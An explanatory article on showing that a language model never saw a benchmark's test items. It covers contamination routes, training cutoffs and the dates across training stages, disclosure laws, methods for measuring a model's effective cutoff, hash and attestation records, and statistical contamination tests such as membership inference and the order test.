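# How to show that an AI model never saw the test: training cutoffs, new questions and live contests

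## What it means for a model not to have seen a test

A benchmark is a set of questions or tasks with known answers that researchers use to measure what an AI model can do. Developers publish benchmark scores with their new models, customers use the scores to compare models, and safety evaluators use some benchmarks to judge whether a model has dangerous abilities. These uses assume that the model worked out its answers. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding agents, gets its abilities from training on a vast body of text, much of it from the public web. Benchmark questions are often on the public web too, sometimes next to their answers. A model that saw the questions in training may score well from memory, and then the score doesn't show how it would do on new problems. Researchers call it contamination when training data contains test questions or answers,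 whether word for word, rephrased or in derived material.

The standard remedy is to hold some data back from training and test on that. This works when whoever runs the test also controls the training data, which is rarely the case with language models. Some test makers therefore use a temporal holdout, a test made only of items that first existed, or first became public, after the model's training ended. Text that had not been written by then cannot be in the training data. But "training ended" is ambiguous, because training runs through several stages, each with its own data and end date.

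A model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, plus a program that uses them to turn input text into output text. Training changes the weights. Here, a model has "seen" a question only if the question's text, or something made from it, was used to change the weights.

### From the first training run to release

Training starts with pretraining. The developer begins with random weights and runs text through the model as tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every position, the model produces a probability for each possible next token, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole process for the Allen Institute for AI's family of models, whose training data is public. The institute pretrained the models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. It then trained them on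 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, a stage called midtraining, and after that on long documents.

Test material gets into pretraining data mostly because nobody kept it out. A crawler copies a code repository that holds a benchmark's files, or a blog post that works through one of its problems; *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists both routes. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) points out that some test makers also take their questions from web pages, so those questions were online before the benchmark existed. Blocking known addresses is only a partial fix. *MidTool* (2026) describes a midtraining data set whose makers excluded benchmark repositories from the code portion but note that test items could still get in through web pages, PDFs or text written by other models.

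A developer can also resume the process months later, which is called continued pretraining. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes continuing to train two Swiss models released in September 2025, the smaller on roughly 4 trillion further tokens and the larger on 2 trillion. The new models have therefore been trained on everything the old ones were, as well as the new text.

A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on example requests with good replies. Preference tuning uses pairs of replies, one better than the other. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Post-training is quicker than the earlier stages, taking about nine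 days for the larger Olmo 3 model compared with about 47.

Post-training data look much more like tests than pretraining data do. They consist largely of questions with answers and coding tasks with automatic checks, so a benchmark item would not stand out among them. In reinforcement learning, a model can be trained toward the official answer without ever seeing it as text, because reaching that answer earns the reward. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that work on detecting contamination had mostly left out this route.

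Test material can also reach a model through text written by other models, at any stage of training. NVIDIA's (2026) documentation for its open model Nemotron 3.5 Lightning lists synthetic data that other models produced from the training portions of well-known benchmarks. This is a legitimate use of the training portions, but the model that wrote the data may also have seen the test portions and may reproduce parts of them. It may also have a later cutoff than the model being trained, and so add newer material to a data set that looks old.

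A benchmark can influence a model even when none of its text is in the training data. Developers save copies of a model during training, run benchmarks on them, and keep the copy that does best. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (2026) raises this concern about a coding benchmark used both as a check during training and in the reported results. NVIDIA's own technical report, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), confirms that benchmarks guide the choice of saved copy. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) uses "benchleaking" for cases where the test's own items enter training, and "benchmaxxing" for tuning toward a benchmark without them. Only benchleaking is contamination. New questions also protect against much benchmaxxing, though a developer can still tune toward the format of a test whose earlier rounds are public.

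Once the developer stops changing a model's weights, nothing written later can have entered them. The developer then releases the model, either by publishing the weights as a file that anyone can download or by keeping them and letting customers send in questions through an online interface, an API. A downloaded file stays as it is, but the developer can swap in a newer version behind an API. This is presumably why *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) treats the release date as a hard upper bound on the training data of downloadable models, and as less reliable for models behind an API.

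### What counts as test material

Suppose a test asks: "How many positive divisors does 360 have?" Training data could contain it in several forms.

| Form | What the training text might contain |
|---|---|
| Word-for-word copy | The question as printed, with or without the answer, 24 |
| Rephrasing | "Count the whole numbers that divide 360 exactly", or a translation |
| Solution without the question | "360 = 2³ × 3² × 5, which gives 4 × 3 × 2 = 24" |
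| Discussion of the item | A forum post warning that people forget to count 1 and 360 |

An exact copy of a test question is easy to define. *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) calls an item an exact contamination if it belongs to both the training data and the test data (d ∈ D_train and d ∈ D_test). Leaked solutions are harder to define. NVIDIA's engineers separate answer leakage from method leakage when they clean their data. A page that explains how to count divisors might leak the method for a question about the divisors of 360, even if it never mentions 360. *Excess Separability* (2026) also counts the document from which the test maker drew the question as contamination, even where the question itself is missing.

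*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) offers a functional rule, under which a training text is a "semantic duplicate" of a test item if learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. In one example, the test item is a programming exercise that asks for a function to flatten a nested list. The training data contained a function that does the same job with a different algorithm and different variable names, so a search for matching strings would find almost nothing in common. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) goes further and includes any neighbouring information the model has met that is sufficient to point toward the right answer. By that standard, a decent textbook counts as contamination, and it becomes hard to say what an uncontaminated model would be. The functional rule seems the better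 limit for the definition, though it too includes texts that have no historical connection with the test.

### The dates that matter

Whether a model could have seen an item depends on when the item was written, when it became public, when the data for each training stage ended, when the developer froze the weights, and when the test took place. Developers often publish only one of these dates, a "training cutoff" that may cover just pretraining. A post-cutoff item is one first published after that date, but the model may still have seen it in a later training stage. For Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, released on 11 August 2026, NVIDIA gives a cutoff of September 2025 for the pretraining data and May 2026 for the post-training data. A question published in January 2026 is too new for the pretraining data but could still have been in the post-training data.

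Here is an invented case of the same shape.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | Pretraining data ends; the developer states this as the training cutoff |
| 10 November 2025 | A test maker writes an original mathematics problem and solves it |
| 1 December 2025 | The test maker posts the problem and solution online |
| 15 January 2026 | A blogger publishes a shorter solution |
| 31 March 2026 | Post-training ends and the developer freezes the weights |
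| 12 May 2026 | The developer releases the model |
| 20 May 2026 | An outside evaluator runs the test, and the model solves the problem |

If the stated date is right, the evaluator can conclude that the problem was not in the pretraining data, but whether the model saw it later is unknown. The problem and its solution were available for four months to whoever was assembling the post-training data, and the blog post was available for about the last ten weeks of that period. However, post-training data include only a small part of what is online. The model's correct answer is weak evidence either way, because an able model and a contaminated one would both produce it.

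If the test maker had written the problem on 10 April, the model could not have seen it, even though the problem would still be older than the release. The model also could not have seen it if the test maker had written it in November and kept it private until 20 May. But if the "new" problem came from a 2019 competition booklet, we could no longer conclude even that the model hadn't seen it in pretraining.

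### Two conditions, either of which is enough

For a test item to affect a model's weights, the item has to be within reach of someone building the training data while the weights can still change. Take away either half and the item cannot have got in. So it is enough to establish one of these:

- The developer froze the model before the item existed.
- The item stayed secret until the test.

*Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (2025) uses much the same two kinds of material as text that was certainly not in a training set: material created after the training cutoff, and private material that no web scraper can reach. The cutoff must be the model's last one, or the test in the invented case above would wrongly count as unseen.

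"Existed" must refer to the content of the item, because rewording an old problem doesn't make it new. Even an original item may match one that somebody else wrote independently years before. Neither of the two conditions rules this out, and only care in writing the questions makes it less likely.

The test has to be kept secret from the developer, from the firms that supply its data, and from any other model whose output the developer uses for training. It usually stays secret for only one use, because running it through the developer's API gives the developer the questions, and the next model could train on them. An evaluator who downloads the weights and runs the model on her own machines avoids this.

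Both conditions concern the model's weights. A frozen model with a web browser can still look up a published answer during the test, so an evaluator who relies on frozen weights must also disable the model's search tools.

### Why absence is harder to show than presence

One good find proves presence. Somebody with the data can point to the page. Somebody with only the model can sometimes get it to write out test questions that appear nowhere in its input, and *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* treats a complete match of that kind as direct evidence. (Even this depends a little on what "in the training data" means. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) makes the point that a model can complete a passage exactly although a search of its training data for matching runs of words would come up empty.)

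Proving that a model never saw a test item means ruling out every form of the item at every stage of training. This is not easy even with full access to the data. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) describes an exhaustive search of 8.3 tebibytes of released training text that finds word-for-word overlaps of 40 words or more but may miss shorter or heavily paraphrased ones. Developers who filter their own data face the same limit. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes a filter that looks for shared eight-word phrases, with an added search for similar meaning and a manual check for the riskiest benchmarks, and states that such filters "cannot rule out all leakage".

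Outsiders have an even harder time showing that a model never saw a test. *Detecting Non-Membership in LLM Training Data via Rank Correlations* (Shetty, Haque and colleagues, 2026) observes that the usual tests for training data are one-sided. They can provide evidence that a model trained on some data, but the lack of such evidence does not establish that the data was absent.

How strongly a clean search counts against contamination depends on how likely the search is to catch it. Let p be the probability of contamination before the search, and s the probability that the search would catch contamination if it were there. Assuming no false alarms, the probability of contamination after a clean result is p(1 − s)/(1 − ps). If p is 50%, a clean result lowers the probability to about 9% when the search catches nine cases in ten, but only to about 47% when it catches one in ten. The value of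 s may well be high for copies, but for rephrasings and stray solutions it is often low and usually unknown. The two conditions avoid this problem because they establish absence without any search.

### Who can observe what

The facts that would settle the question are spread over several parties.

| Party | Can observe | Has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its training data, the dates of each stage, the freeze | What its data suppliers and other models put into the data; whether a test is really new |
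| Test maker | When the item was written, where it came from, who has had access | Everything about training |
| Outside evaluator | The model's answers; with downloadable weights, also the weights; with open training, also the data | Whatever the developer withholds |
| Reader | The published score, the stated cutoff, the item's publication date | Nearly everything else |

The evaluator's row varies most, depending on what the developer releases. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) sets out what each kind of release discloses. With API access alone, an outsider can only query the model. Open weights add the model's parameters and architecture. Open training, as with Olmo 3 and Apertus, adds the data, the procedure and the settings. According to *Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2026), most developers of the most capable models do not release their training data. For those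 models, an outsider depends on the developer's attestation, meaning its own statement about data and dates, and the developer has commercial reasons to prefer a flattering answer.

A developer can know when the model was frozen, and a test maker can know that an item stayed secret. Usually neither can vouch for what the other knows, but either fact is enough on its own. When a model's weights can be downloaded and many people have copies, anyone can confirm that the file has not changed since a given day. A question that first arose after that day cannot have been in the model's training data, whatever the developer says about cutoffs.

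## Stated training cutoffs and the records that could confirm them

Waiting for questions written after a model was released for download is safe but slow, and the strongest models can't be downloaded. Evaluators therefore often rely on the developer's stated training cutoff. The strength of the evidence from a test on later questions depends on what that date covers and whether anyone can check it.

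### What developers publish

OpenAI states one date per model. Its *GPT-6 Astra* page lists a "knowledge cutoff" of 30 April 2026 but does not define the term or mention post-training.

Anthropic's documentation gives two dates. The "reliable knowledge cutoff" is the date through which a model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable, and the "training data cutoff" marks the end of the broader range of data used. In October 2025, Anthropic illustrated the difference with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on public information through July 2025 but had reliable knowledge only through January. Only the later date is useful for a temporal holdout, because a question posted in April 2025 falls after the earlier date but could easily be in the training data. The two dates now sometimes coincide. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page lists June 2026 for both, for a model released on 1 September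 2026.

Other developers disclose less. *LLM Knowledge Cutoff Dates*, a June 2026 comparison of official and secondary sources, lists only the year 2026 for Alibaba's newest Qwen models and reports that the Chinese developer Moonshot has no central list of cutoffs. It lists January 2025 for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, which was released sixteen months later. If that date covers only pretraining, post-training could have included more than a year of later material.

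One developer's pages can also give different cutoffs for the same model. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Models overview* gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a reliable cutoff of August 2025 and a training data cutoff of January 2026. Two months later, Anthropic's help page *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gave August 2025 as the end of that model's training data. An evaluator who trusted the help page would have treated material from September 2025 to January 2026 as unseen, though the training data may have included it. This looks like an editing slip, but it matters when the date is the only evidence. By 31 October 2026, *Models overview* referred readers to Anthropic's Transparency Hub for both cutoffs. The hub's summary tables for the newest models, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, had no row for a cutoff (Anthropic, 2026). The hub had such a row in July 2025, with a date for Claude Opus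 4 and Sonnet 4.

None of these pages gives a separate date for post-training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes post-training in general terms but gives only one knowledge cutoff, May 2026. NVIDIA's separate dates for the two stages of Nemotron 3.5 Lightning are much more useful to an evaluator.

### What the law requires

Since 2 August 2025, Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act has required every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of its training content on an official template, as the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* sets out. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, give the summary's purpose as transparency and helping people exercise their rights, especially over copyright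 and personal data. On the template, providers are asked for the latest date on which they acquired or collected training data and the period in which their own web crawlers were collecting, though it was not designed for checking benchmarks.

Those answers can differ from the stated cutoff. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5* page lists May 2026 for both of the company's cutoffs. The *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for the same model reports that Anthropic acquired some data up to July 2026 and ran its crawler from March 2024 to July 2026, the month of the release. The summary counts reinforcement-learning prompts and preference data as training content, so post-training may account for the extra two months. Either way, a question posted in June 2026 falls after the stated cutoff but may still have been in the training data.

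An acquisition date records when the developer obtained the content, which may have been written much earlier. A book that Anthropic scanned in July 2026 may be fifty years old. But nothing written after the last acquisition date can be in the data, so that date is better for a temporal holdout than a "knowledge cutoff", provided it is accurate and covers every stage of training.

A training summary can be worded too loosely to establish a cutoff. OpenAI states in its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) that it collected "some data" no later than February 2026, which, read literally, sets no end date for the rest. OpenAI presumably means that collection ended in February, but that would still be two months after the cutoff of 1 December 2025 that *LLM Knowledge Cutoff Dates* reports for the model. The summary is also meant to cover all later releases in the model's lifecycle.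 According to the law firm WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*, a provider that continues training a model after release must update its summary every six months, or sooner if the change is material. A summary can therefore be months behind the model that customers are using.

Compliance was slow at first. In December 2025, Open Future complained in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) that OpenAI, Google and Mistral had released new models without any meaningful summary. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. Five days later, the AI Accountability Lab reported in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) that it had found 39 summaries and that about 20 were missing. It graded the summaries mostly C for transparency and C- to D for usefulness. The lab's list of models without a discoverable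 summary, *GPAI Training Transparency*, includes Gemini 3.6 Flash, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 4.6.

The EU also has a Code of Practice for these models. Unlike the template, the code is voluntary, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act* page. Its documentation form has entries for release dates and how the developer obtained its data. Signatories fill in the form for regulators and companies that build on the model, so it is of little use to an outside evaluator.

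California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, requires more detail about dates. Developers of generative AI systems offered to Californians must post a high-level summary of their training data sets. The summary must include when they collected the data, a notice if collection is continuing, and the dates they first used the data sets in development. The statute defines training to include fine-tuning, so it also covers post-training data. It does not require developers to tie a date to a particular stage or supply evidence, and a developer can probably comply by giving a broad range of years.

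### Measuring a cutoff from outside

Outsiders can estimate a model's effective cutoff, the point where its knowledge ends, by testing what it knows about different periods. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term and defined it separately for each source in the training data, such as Wikipedia or a newspaper. The models in the study are old now, but the causes of error it found are worth knowing.

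Their method uses perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. For a text of N tokens it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th token, given the tokens before it. A model that gives every token a probability of 1/20 has a perplexity of 20. Text like the training data tends to get a lower value. Cheng and colleagues took 5,000 of the most heavily edited Wikipedia pages and collected a version of each for every month from April 2016 to April 2023. They measured a model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of every version, dropped the most extreme 2.5% at each end and averaged the rest by month. The month with the lowest average is the effective cutoff for Wikipedia. They ran a similar test on New York Times articles, with 500 different articles for each month. The method needs the model's token probabilities, which is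 easy with open weights and often impossible through an API.

It worked well on models trained on the Pile, a public data set that contains three copies of a Wikipedia snapshot from March 2020. Perplexity was lowest for that month. RedPajama gave a stranger result. Its training data included a Wikipedia snapshot from March 2023, yet the model fitted the Wikipedia of mid-2019 best. Cheng and colleagues then searched the training data itself, indexing nearly 4 trillion tokens from several models' training sets, and found two causes:

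- **Old pages in new web crawls.** Common Crawl, a public archive that most developers use, publishes regular snapshots of the web, but a 2023 snapshot contains many copies of Wikipedia pages as they stood years earlier. More than 80% of the Wikipedia documents in RedPajama's data were versions from before 2023.
- **Failed deduplication.** Developers try to remove repeated documents, but their filters missed copies that differed only in spacing or citation numbers. The makers of another data set, RefinedWeb, excluded Wikipedia's own site and still took in Wikipedia text from other sites.

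In both cases the model's knowledge is older than its data. RedPajama's training set included the March 2023 snapshot, even though the perplexity curve pointed to 2019. Anyone who took 2019 as the cutoff for a temporal holdout would have been wrong by almost four years and could have tested the model on material it had trained on.

LLMLagBench, the test by Pęzik and colleagues at the University of Lodz, needs only a model's answers, so it also works through an API. The team collected about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025 and had a language model draft some 8,400 questions from them. They then manually selected the 1,713 that nobody could have answered reliably before the reported event, about seven for each week of the period. One asks for the date the actor Adan Canto died. Another model scores each answer from 0 to 2 against the correct one, and its scores agreed closely with those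 of two human graders on a sample of 500.

The team then puts the scores in order of date and runs an algorithm called PELT to find where the average changes. PELT chooses breakpoints that minimise

(sum of the costs of all segments) + β × (number of breakpoints).

To find a change in the average, the algorithm can measure each segment's squared error, which is the sum of squared distances between its scores and their mean. Suppose ten answers score 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0. As one segment, they have a mean of 1 and a squared error of 10. A break in the middle reduces the error to 0 but adds the penalty β, so the algorithm makes the break if β is below 10. The number of breaks doesn't have to be fixed in advance, so the method can find several partial cutoffs in one model.

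| Model | Stated cutoff | Model's own answer | Measured breakpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 (xAI) | November 2024 | Autumn 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (OpenAI) | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |

Grok-4's cutoff is easy to confirm. The model scored about 1.7 until late 2024, when its refusals rose from 6.5% to 77%, close to the date xAI had given. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 up to February 2023, 0.93 from then to December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. For GPT-OSS-120B, the three dates are spread over almost three years. It averaged only 0.72 on news from before its breakpoint, and afterwards it still answered most questions instead of declining. When asked for their cutoffs, all three models gave dates that were too early, so a model's own account of its cutoff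 is close to worthless.

Pęzik and colleagues suggest that Claude Sonnet 4's first break may mark the end of an initial pretraining run, with only selective updates after it. That's possible, but their results give some reason for doubt. At least thirteen of the models they tested, from nine developers including Google, Meta, Mistral, Amazon and Moonshot, have a break in February 2023. A shared cause, such as a change in the web data they all use or in the difficulty of the questions, seems more likely than so many companies stopping data collection in the same month. Model size also affects the measured breaks. Google states the same cutoff, August 2024, for two sizes of Gemma 3, but the last measured break is in May 2024 for the larger and January 2024 for the smaller.

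### Why ignorance of the news proves little

These measurements can refute a stated cutoff but can't confirm one. If a model without search tools reliably answers questions about events after the stated date, and it couldn't answer them by guessing, the date is wrong. But a model that can't answer questions about news from June 2026 may still have trained on a mathematics problem from that month.

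This is partly because a developer who adds a batch of recent competition problems or coding tasks in post-training adds almost no news with them. Another reason is that about ten outlets carried each story that LLMLagBench uses, so a model trained on that week's news had many chances to learn it, whereas a test item may exist on a single page. A developer could collect that page but too little news to move the average score. News is also a poor sample of the web. Cheng and colleagues note that Common Crawl stopped collecting New York Times articles over copyright, and a developer that avoids newspapers for legal reasons could still collect code and mathematics.

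Refusals add another problem. Developers can train a model to decline questions about events after a certain date, and then it will seem ignorant of things it has read. LLMLagBench tracks refusals for this reason, but a refusal does not reveal what the model would have answered. (A developer who wanted to mislead could use the same training to make a false date look true.)

### Records that would be harder to dispute

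The simplest strong record is the **release date of open weights**, because no stage of training can have used data from after that date. The evaluator only has to wait for questions written after the release, though this means she can't run a strict test on release day. Pęzik and colleagues list a release date of 5 August 2025 for GPT-OSS-120B, thirteen months after its stated cutoff. A strict evaluator has to discard every question from those thirteen months, even though most of them were probably never in the training data. Developers of open models, including OpenAI, supply this record by releasing the weights. GPT-6 Astra and the Claude models have no public weights, so their release dates limit only the training data of the version the API served on that day.

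**A published hash** could extend the same guarantee to closed models. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters. Changing one bit of the file gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same one. The procedure would run as follows:

1. The developer freezes the weights and computes their hash.
2. It publishes the hash somewhere that it cannot backdate, such as a public log kept by others.
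3. Test makers write new questions.
4. An inspector computes the hash of the weights used in the test and compares it with the published one.

If the hash of the tested weights matches one recorded before the questions were written, those weights existed before the questions did. The check works without revealing anything about the training data. Computing a hash takes minutes, and model repositories such as Hugging Face already display hashes for the large files they host.

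The fourth step is difficult for a closed model, because someone outside the company needs access to the weights, or at least has to trust the machine that reads them. An outsider who sends questions to an API cannot tell which file produced the answers. Developers also serve compressed versions of their models, each with its own hash, so they would have to publish a hash for every version. Publishing hashes would still take little effort, so it is a little surprising that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI includes a hash of weights or data in its EU summary.

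A hash dates the weights but not the training data. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud, 2023) proposes **proofs of training data** for that purpose. The developer keeps a transcript of the training run, containing the code, the settings, the data in order, and copies of the weights saved during training. A verifier picks some of the saved copies, repeats the training that followed each one on the listed data, and checks that the result is close to the next saved copy. The developer also commits in advance to the random seed that sets the starting weights, so that it cannot choose a convenient starting point afterwards.

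Repeating the training takes a lot of compute, so Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud add a check that takes less. A model briefly overfits to whatever it has just been trained on. If the listed data was used in a given stretch of training, the model's error on that data should fall unusually far by the end of the stretch and then partly rise again. In their experiments, their checks caught every attack known from earlier work on such proofs. An evaluator could use the same effect to search for her own test items, by measuring the error on them at each saved copy of the model and looking for a sudden dip. That should be more sensitive than testing the finished model, because the dip has had time to fade by then.

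In principle this comes close to what a temporal holdout needs. If the developer published a hash of its data before a question existed, and the transcript shows that the weights came from that data alone, nobody has to search the data for the question. The weak point is showing that no other data was used. One stretch of a transcript can easily hold a few hundred test questions. If a transcript has 1,000 stretches and the developer slipped a benchmark into one, repeating 10 at random gives the verifier a 1% chance of catching it.

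Verifying training this way is also difficult in practice. Each saved copy of a model with 100 billion parameters takes about 200 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so 1,000 copies take 200 terabytes, not counting the extra state a verifier needs to resume training. Someone outside the company must also see the data, which developers guard closely. Different chips also round numbers differently, so an honest repetition of the training does not match exactly. Megha Srivastava, Simran Arora and Dan Boneh addressed the rounding problem in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) by having the developer record certain rounding decisions. They reproduced the training of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, exactly on different types of chip.

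Cryptography could remove the need to show anyone the data. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues produced a proof that a model results from training on data the developer has committed to, without revealing the model or the data. A verifier can check the proof in a fraction of a second, but producing it took about 15 minutes per training step for an image model with 10 million parameters. Large language models have thousands of times as many parameters and train for many steps, so the method is far from practical for them. No frontier developer appears to have published either kind of proof of training data.

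**Hardware attestation** uses processors that contain a secret key and can sign a report of what software they are running. NVIDIA's data-centre chips have included this feature since the H100. Anyone can check the signature against the manufacturer's certificate. During training, such a report could link the hash of the data to the hash of the resulting weights. During a test, it could show that the weights behind an API match a hash published months earlier, which would supply the missing fourth step above. Vasisht Duddu and colleagues built a prototype for the training case in *Laminator* (2024).

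Attestation needs far less computing than a cryptographic proof, but the developer has to run the whole job in the chips' protected mode, which is harder for training across thousands of chips than for answering questions on a few. Apple uses attestation in its Private Cloud Compute service, where an iPhone sends a request only to servers verified to be running published software. This protects users' privacy but doesn't show what the model was trained on. No frontier developer seems to offer attestation for training data.

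Everyone must also trust the chip, which is usually in the developer's own building. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Jalen Chuang and colleagues extracted attestation keys from current Intel and AMD servers by attaching a device to the memory, using equipment that cost under $1,000. An owner with such a key can sign a false report. Attestation therefore protects well against a mistaken date or an outside intruder, but less well against the owner of the machines.

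## Searching a finished model for traces of the test

Cutoffs and hashes limit what a developer could have trained on. Researchers have also looked for signs of a particular test in finished models. The methods they can use depend on their access. Searching the training data requires the developer's cooperation, and two statistical methods require the probability that the model gives to each token. Anyone with a chat window can ask a model to recite a question.

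### Overlap search, for those who have the training data

The usual search looks for runs of words that occur both in the test and in the training data. If the runs are five words long, for example, "How many positive divisors does 360 have?" contains three. A program indexes every run in a benchmark, then picks out the training documents that contain many of them. *IronLLM* (2026), a report on small language models for robots, describes a version that gives rare phrases more weight and considers the overlap with the question and the answer together.

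This finds copies but misses rewordings such as "Count the whole numbers that divide 360 exactly", which shares no five-word run with the original. The IronLLM developers therefore also searched their fine-tuning data by meaning. A model turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings. A training example counts as contaminated only if it means the same as a test item and asks for the same thing.

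The searcher has to choose the length of the runs and how much overlap is too much. Short runs cause false alarms because ordinary writing is repetitive. Duan, Suri and colleagues measured this in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), using the Pile, the public data set with the known Wikipedia snapshot. Wikipedia articles outside its training portion still shared about a third of their seven-word runs with it, and unseen GitHub code shared 77%. Longer runs reduce the false alarms but make rewordings even harder to catch. *Excess Separability* cites experiments in which rephrased test items escaped this kind of search and still raised scores.

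### Membership inference, for those who have token probabilities

Membership inference means guessing from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data. The simplest method uses the loss, which is the logarithm of the perplexity described earlier. A text from the training data should have a low loss, but so should any text that is easy to predict, such as a standard legal notice. One refinement tries to correct for this by subtracting a second model's loss on the same text, and another by looking only at the tokens to which the original model gave the lowest probabilities.

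Researchers usually measure success by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen seen text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unseen one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1. Duan and colleagues tried five methods on models with up to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the Pile, so they knew which texts the models had seen. Except on GitHub code, no method got above 0.6. They suggest this is because a model goes through its enormous training data only about once, so a single text leaves little trace, and because "unseen" texts are full of phrases the model has seen.

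Earlier studies had reported AUCs above 0.7. In those studies, the seen texts dated from before the model's cutoff and the unseen texts from after it. Duan and colleagues copied this design, with Wikipedia articles from before March 2020 as the seen texts and articles created since August 2023 as the unseen ones. The best AUC on Wikipedia rose from 0.579 to 0.796, with the same model and the same method. The newer articles shared only 14% of their seven-word runs with the training data, and presumably many were about people and events that the model had never met. The method was mostly telling old text from new. (Duan and colleagues could not reproduce the earlier experiments exactly, so they leave open whether dates explain all of the difference.)

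This is a problem for combining membership inference with a temporal holdout. Texts written after a model's release are the easiest to certify as unseen, but their later date also makes them a bad comparison group.

Membership inference also fails on reworded text. When Duan and colleagues changed a few tokens in texts from the training data, the methods classified them as unseen, often more confidently than they did texts that really were unseen.

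Better methods have helped only somewhat. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained many reference models to compare with the target and still got AUCs below 0.7 in practical settings. An outsider could hardly do the same for a frontier model. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, argued that membership inference works if it pools weak signals from many documents. This seems to suit benchmarks, which have hundreds or thousands of items.

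Searching a finished model for traces of the test has not worked well so far. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested three pooled methods on 25 open models with up to 27 billion parameters. Only 201 of 335 results (60%) were correct, and each method failed for a different reason.

LLM Dataset Inference compares the suspect items with items that the model certainly hasn't seen. It worked when the two groups were otherwise alike. But it wrongly indicated that three sizes of OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, had trained on the training portions of two benchmarks, MMLU and DROP. The likely cause is that each benchmark's training and test portions differ in style or difficulty, which is another form of the date problem. The method also failed to detect that all the medical models had trained on the training portion of a medical exam benchmark.

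Post-Hoc Dataset Inference replaces real unseen items with artificial ones written by a small model. When the small model learned from 2,000 documents, about the size of a benchmark, its text was too easy to tell from the real documents, and 12 of 32 results were correct. The number of correct results rose to 23 when the small model learned from nearly the whole data set.

The third method, CoDeC, places another item from the same benchmark before the item being tested. The extra example usually helps a model predict data from an unfamiliar data set but helps little with a familiar one. CoDeC can roughly separate sources that a model trained on from ones it didn't, but it gives almost the same score to the training and test portions of one benchmark. An evaluator needs to tell these portions apart because training on the training portion is legitimate.

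### The order test

Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, avoid the problem of comparison groups by comparing a benchmark with itself. If a test maker shuffles 1,000 questions and publishes them as a file, a model trained on that file may have learned their order as well as the questions themselves. For a model that never saw the file, the published order is no different from any other random order.

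The evaluator makes, say, 99 further shuffles and measures the probability that the model gives to each version of the whole file. If the model never saw the file, the published order is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it comes first with a probability of 1 in 100. In general,

p = (1 + number of shuffles more probable than the published order) / (1 + number of shuffles).

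This p-value is the chance of a ranking this high if the model did not train on the file. It is not the chance that the model is clean, which also depends on how likely contamination was beforehand. Every version contains the same questions, so their difficulty, style and date cannot affect the result.

With 99 shuffles, p can never fall below 0.01. Oren and colleagues therefore also cut the file into about 50 pieces, compare the published order of each piece with the average of its shuffles, and test whether the average difference is above zero. To measure the test's sensitivity, they planted ten test sets, with between 1 and 100 copies of each, in 20 billion tokens of training data and trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on it. The p-value was below one in ten billion for every set with at least ten copies. For the three sets with a single copy, it was between 0.16 and 0.48, too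 high to count as detection. In a second experiment, detection became reliable at about four copies.

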